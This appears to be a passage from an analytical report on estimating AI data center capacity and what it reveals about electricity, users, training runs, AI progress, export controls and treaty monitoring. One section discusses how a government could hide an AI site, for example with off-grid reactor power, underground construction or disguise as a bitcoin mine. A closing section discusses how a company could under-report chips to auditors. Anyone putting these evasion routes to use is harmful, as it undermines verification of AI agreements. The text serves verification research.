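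Chip sales suggest that most of China's capacity is outside Horinger, Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu. Epoch AI estimates that the three sites together hold about 290,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so at least two-thirds were elsewhere or not yet installed. The sales figure is only a synthesis of analysts' estimates, but many scattered sites would fit Epoch AI's 2025 description of dozens of Chinese developers sharing a limited supply of chips.

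Supply also limits how much Chinese-made capacity analysts could be missing. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This limit doesn't apply to Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could smuggle in or rent abroad. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers verify their buyers' identities.

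### Could a government hide a large site?

Most of the missing capacity is uncounted because its owners have had no reason to publish the address, not because they hid it. A government that wanted to break an AI treaty would have to do much more to keep a site out of the count. Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10,000 H100e, described earlier, applies only if nobody tries to hide the site. If someone does, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied concealment.

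*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that servers with 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. With the overheads used earlier, the whole facility would need about 200 MW. GB200-generation chips could provide the same computing with about 116 MW, so better chips make a site of a given computing capacity easier to hide.

The same study notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power such a site without the grid. It could also build the site underground, where a satellite might detect the digging but not its purpose. The site would still have to release more than 100 MW of heat.

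A hidden AI site on the grid might pass as a bitcoin mine. Both use a large and steady amount of power, so an inspector with only the electricity records would have trouble telling them apart. The Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

People are more likely to expose a secret site. At Epoch AI's usual cost per megawatt, a site with 100,000 H100e would cost about $3 billion, and many builders, suppliers and technicians would know about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to find secret projects, and says they could be ready within a year.

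Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip sales to estimate how large a hidden site could be. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips without a known owner, and treat this as a rough maximum for the largest hidden cluster. This limit is loose, because a site with a million H100e would be the third largest in the world. It also holds only if no known owner has a secret site.

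Physical evidence gives a much tighter limit at that size. Even with GB200 chips, a million H100e would need roughly 1,160 MW of facility power, about ten times the power of the site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide.

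## What does capacity say about training, use and AI progress?

A capacity estimate is an upper limit on what a site can do. People usually want to know something else, such as how much electricity the site uses, which company uses its chips, or how powerful a model it could train. Answering these questions takes further assumptions, some of which are weaker than the capacity estimate.

### From capacity to electricity

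An analyst can convert capacity to annual electricity use with a load factor:

Annual electricity use = facility power × load factor × 8,760 hours

Guidi and colleagues applied this formula to 403 American hyperscale data centers for the year to April 2025. They had no meter readings, so they tried four load factors:

| Load factor | What it assumes | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Ordinary servers, at sites built for the servers' rated power | 67.7 TWh |
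| 58% (central) | Ordinary servers, at sites built for their measured peak | 81.8 TWh |
| 66.3% | The sites are as busy as their servers | 93.5 TWh |
| 70% | Many of the sites train AI | 98.6 TWh |

The 66.3% comes from earlier estimates that hyperscale servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and at 34.2% of full power the rest of the time. Guidi and colleagues think this is probably too high for a whole facility. Owners size the electrical equipment for the hottest days and for servers they may add later, so even a busy site rarely uses all of it.

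A second calculation to check the central figure, based on typical cooling needs in each region, gave 59%. This check is fairly weak because it assumes that owners build in a 30% margin, and a 20% margin would give 64%.

Another rough check gives a lower figure. Guidi and colleagues started with 675 sites but could measure only 403. If the other sites are the same size on average, all 675 could use about 236 TWh a year at full power. The study's benchmark for all American hyperscale sites, derived from International Energy Agency figures, is about 120 TWh, or 51% of that. The unmeasured sites may well be smaller, though, which would raise the percentage.

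None of these figures was designed for the giant AI campuses. The study could not identify which sites ran AI, and it ended before the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle opened. The model behind the 48% and 58% figures gives 62–75% for sites that train AI, which is close to Epoch AI's assumption of 60–80%.

Epoch AI's 96 sites have 19,600 MW of facility power. Over a full year, they would use 82–100 TWh at the load factors for ordinary servers, or 106–129 TWh at those for AI training. The higher range is the better guess, but it comes from a model rather than meter readings. It may be too high for sites that mainly serve users, since user demand varies over the day. Companies don't publish how much of each site's work is training and how much is serving users.

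For a site that is still growing, the date of the capacity figure can matter more than the load factor. Epoch AI's timeline shows Abilene growing from 206 MW of IT power at the start of 2026 to a projected 824 MW at the end, with an average of about 430 MW over the year. Multiplying the December capacity by 8,760 hours would overestimate the year's electricity use by about 90% at any load factor.

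### From site to user

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 276,000 H100e. SpaceX still owns the chips. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using them by June 1. The change of user was not visible in a satellite image from mid-June, which showed no major changes since February apart from some solar panels beside the building.

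At the start of June, the two clusters running at Colossus 2 had about 550,000 H100e. If SpaceX was keeping all of that capacity for its own models, an analyst who still counted Colossus 1 would have overestimated the computing power behind those models by half.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

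These owners don't use all their computing capacity to develop leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Google has its own leading lab but rents some chips to Anthropic, a competitor, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* excludes rented-out chips when it estimates what Google DeepMind has.

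A developer's best-known site can also be a small part of its computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100e, so OpenAI's share was 2–3 million. Abilene had 255,000 H100e at the time, about a tenth of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

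Spending also helps show who uses the computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At the contract's rate of $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX would have received more than a third of that. One contract can therefore substantially change a developer's computing supply within a few months without any change to the map of sites.

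### From capacity to a training run

Researchers usually measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A site's capacity sets a limit on how many it can perform in a given time:

Training operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization here means the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It differs from the load factor because a chip waiting for data does little arithmetic but still draws power. A site could easily have a load factor of 75% and a utilization of 30%.

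Epoch AI estimates Abilene's peak at about 2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. At 30% utilization, the site would perform 6 × 10^20 per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 167,000 seconds, or just under two days. Smaller sites would take longer:

| Site | H100e | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1,019,000 | 2 days |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 7 days |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 24 days |
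| An invented small site | 10,000 | 195 days |

The 30% is an assumption. The times would double if the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, but Abilene would still need less than a week.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define the most advanced models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A large site can perform that many operations so quickly that an outsider might expect every leading model to exceed the figure by a wide margin.

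Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores.

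In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov described making one such outside estimate, which put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on the cost of running them. Nesov now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26. If so, the estimate was at least three times too high for those models, a larger error than Epoch AI expects for the capacity of a typical site.

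Anthropic's disclosure gave no figures for individual models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The disclosure doesn't cover other companies. Epoch AI's highest training estimate for any model, as reported by Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Abilene could perform that many in 18 days. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

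Anthropic has some interest in looking efficient, but its disclosure is more credible because it also supports a rule that would affect the company more than most of its competitors. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold to 10^25 operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

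### Does more capacity mean faster progress?

Kaplan explains the low figures by arguing that better algorithms, not larger training runs, have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If so, the size of a company's largest site poorly predicts how good its next model will be.

Data from both companies partly support this. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But 机器之心 reports that their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. This shows that a model can improve even when its pretraining loss barely changes. Reinforcement learning also uses computing, though, so better algorithms may not explain all of the improvement.

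OpenAI's data are harder to explain with hardware. The evaluator METR estimated that the company's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 without a similar acceleration, so nobody could have predicted the change in loss from data center capacity. However, OpenAI's scores on capability tests haven't accelerated as much, so it's unclear how much the faster fall in loss matters in practice.

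Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and much of this work never counts toward a finished model's computing total. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports this for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the Chinese companies, it compared computing bills with the estimated cost of training the models they released about three months later.

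Economists sometimes describe the role of experiments with a formula. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this one:

Software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same labor, doubling compute would make progress 37% faster. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research work. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more compute to test the extra ideas, and that this cuts AI's share to less than half.

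The exponents in the formula are assumptions. A good reason to buy more computing also doesn't prove that Anthropic used it for research. You's estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year fits the argument, but that total also includes the cost of serving customers.

Growth in capacity can understate growth in the work AI does for users. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast of the supply of AI agents based on H100e alone would have been too low by a factor of almost two.

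To relate a site's capacity to AI progress, an analyst needs to know how the developer divides its computing between research and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report this division, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Capacity also doesn't show when a developer changes its plans. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, but its data centers will look no different during the delay.

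### Forecasting the growth of computing

Analysts can forecast growth with estimates that are wrong by a fairly large factor, as long as that factor stays the same over time. If every figure is 40% too high, the growth rate is still right.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*. Cottier fitted the trend to only 10 record-holding sites, then varied their sizes and dates at random to see how much estimation errors could affect the result. In 90% of these simulations, growth was between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year, a doubling time of roughly 5 to 10 months.

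For record-holding sites, Cottier expects the capacity estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and the start date to be within three months. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, an error of a factor of 1.3 equals less than three months of growth. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to show that the largest sites are growing very quickly, but not whether growth sped up or slowed down in a particular year.

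The trend has held so far. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from then, it would reach 1.47 million in early December 2026, almost exactly Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2. The match is partly luck, because starting in August, when Colossus 1 had only 25,000 H100e running, would give a much lower figure.

The next few years are less certain. In June, Cottier expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion would bring the record back to the trend. Epoch AI has since cut its projection for Cedar Rapids to 2.25 million H100e. The simple trend from Colossus 1 would reach about 4.8 million H100e in December 2027, so Cedar Rapids would be well below the trend even if QTS finished it by then.

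The seven-month doubling time for the single-site record doesn't apply to the world's total computing, since new global capacity doubles only every nine months. At these rates, the single-site record would grow about 36-fold over three years, and new global capacity about 16-fold.

### Planning the grid

A utility building a substation needs to know the peak demand at one location, probably to within about 10%. Outside estimates aren't that accurate. If Epoch AI's usual error for IT power also applies to facility power, a site estimated at 300 MW could easily need 210 or 420 MW. The utility can ask the customer for a better figure and later check it with a meter.

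Load factors are also unsuitable for sizing lines and transformers, because they measure average use and this equipment has to carry the peak. A site that averages 60% of its capacity may come much closer to 100% on a hot afternoon, when other customers also need the most power.

Average use matters more for planning a region's annual fuel and generation needs, and the estimates are better for this purpose. In Guidi and colleagues' central scenario, hyperscale sites on PJM's grid used 37.5 TWh, an average of about 4,300 MW. Across the full range of load factors, the average would be about 3,500 to 5,200 MW. That 1,700 MW of uncertainty is small compared with the 66,000 MW of growth PJM expects in its summer peak by 2036.

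The larger question for planners is which proposed data centers will be built, and when. A satellite image can help answer this even if it gives a poor estimate of capacity, because it can show that a site due to open next summer is still a field. But planners would need the date to within a few months, and even Epoch AI's dates for big campuses have been several months too early.

### Judging export controls

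Supporters and critics of US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China both want to know how far China lags. For a broad comparison, an error of a factor of two may be acceptable. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at about 9 to 1 and argues that the United States therefore has a large enough lead to slow its AI research for the sake of safety. If the true ratio were 4.5 to 1, the advantage would still be large.

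Errors in estimates of computing also matter less once an analyst converts computing to research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing as a Chinese one, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. With the same ratio, the exponent in Tadepalli's formula gives 1.8. If the ratio were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the formula would give a result between 1.5 and 2.0.

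However, these comparisons need national totals, which site lists can't supply. A site's location also doesn't show which country's companies use it, since a Chinese company can rent chips abroad.

To enforce the controls at a particular site, officials would need to know which chips are inside. Outside estimates are too unreliable for that, as the revision at Wuhu showed. Purchase records or an inspection would be much better evidence of smuggling.

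Epoch AI estimates that Horinger alone could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, or two months with 16-bit numbers, so the controls are unlikely to prevent China from completing one training run of that size. They could still limit how many experiments Chinese companies run and how many users they serve. Rough totals are good enough for judging that effect.

### Monitoring an international agreement

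The accuracy monitors would need depends on what an agreement limits. If it limited the size of data centers, they would have to find every site above the limit and estimate its capacity to within perhaps a factor of 1.5. Current methods come close to this for campuses of several hundred megawatts that nobody is trying to hide. A government that broke the agreement would have a reason to hide the site, so the Federation of American Scientists seems right to recommend satellite images as one layer of verification among several.

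A limit on the size of a training run would be much harder to monitor. A developer could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days with about 22,000 H100e, at the same 30% utilization. With GB200-generation chips, that takes only about 18 MW of IT power, less than almost any site on Epoch AI's list. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 2 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably recognize a data center. Nearly all large sites could exceed either limit within weeks, so their capacity can't be used to tell whether they have.

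Some proposals would instead limit how much computing a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what their chips do and let independent auditors check the records. In its example, a company cuts research on more capable models from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses more than half to serve customers. The company's data centers don't change, so capacity estimates couldn't show whether it had kept its promise.

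Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Outside estimates are far less accurate, but they could help auditors check the total. If a company reported chips at four sites and satellite images showed a fifth, the auditors would know to ask about it. A modest omission at a known site would be harder to catch. If a company logged 100,000 H100e at a site with 140,000, the difference would be within the usual error of an outside estimate.

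Anthropic's disclosure has made some supporters of such agreements more pessimistic. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring computing. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computing than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and monitors would have many more clusters to watch.

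Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that a new model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with this year's better algorithms, and that a stronger one would take more. If so, monitoring large sites could still slow the spread of the most capable models, but each further improvement in algorithms would mean inspectors need to find smaller sites.
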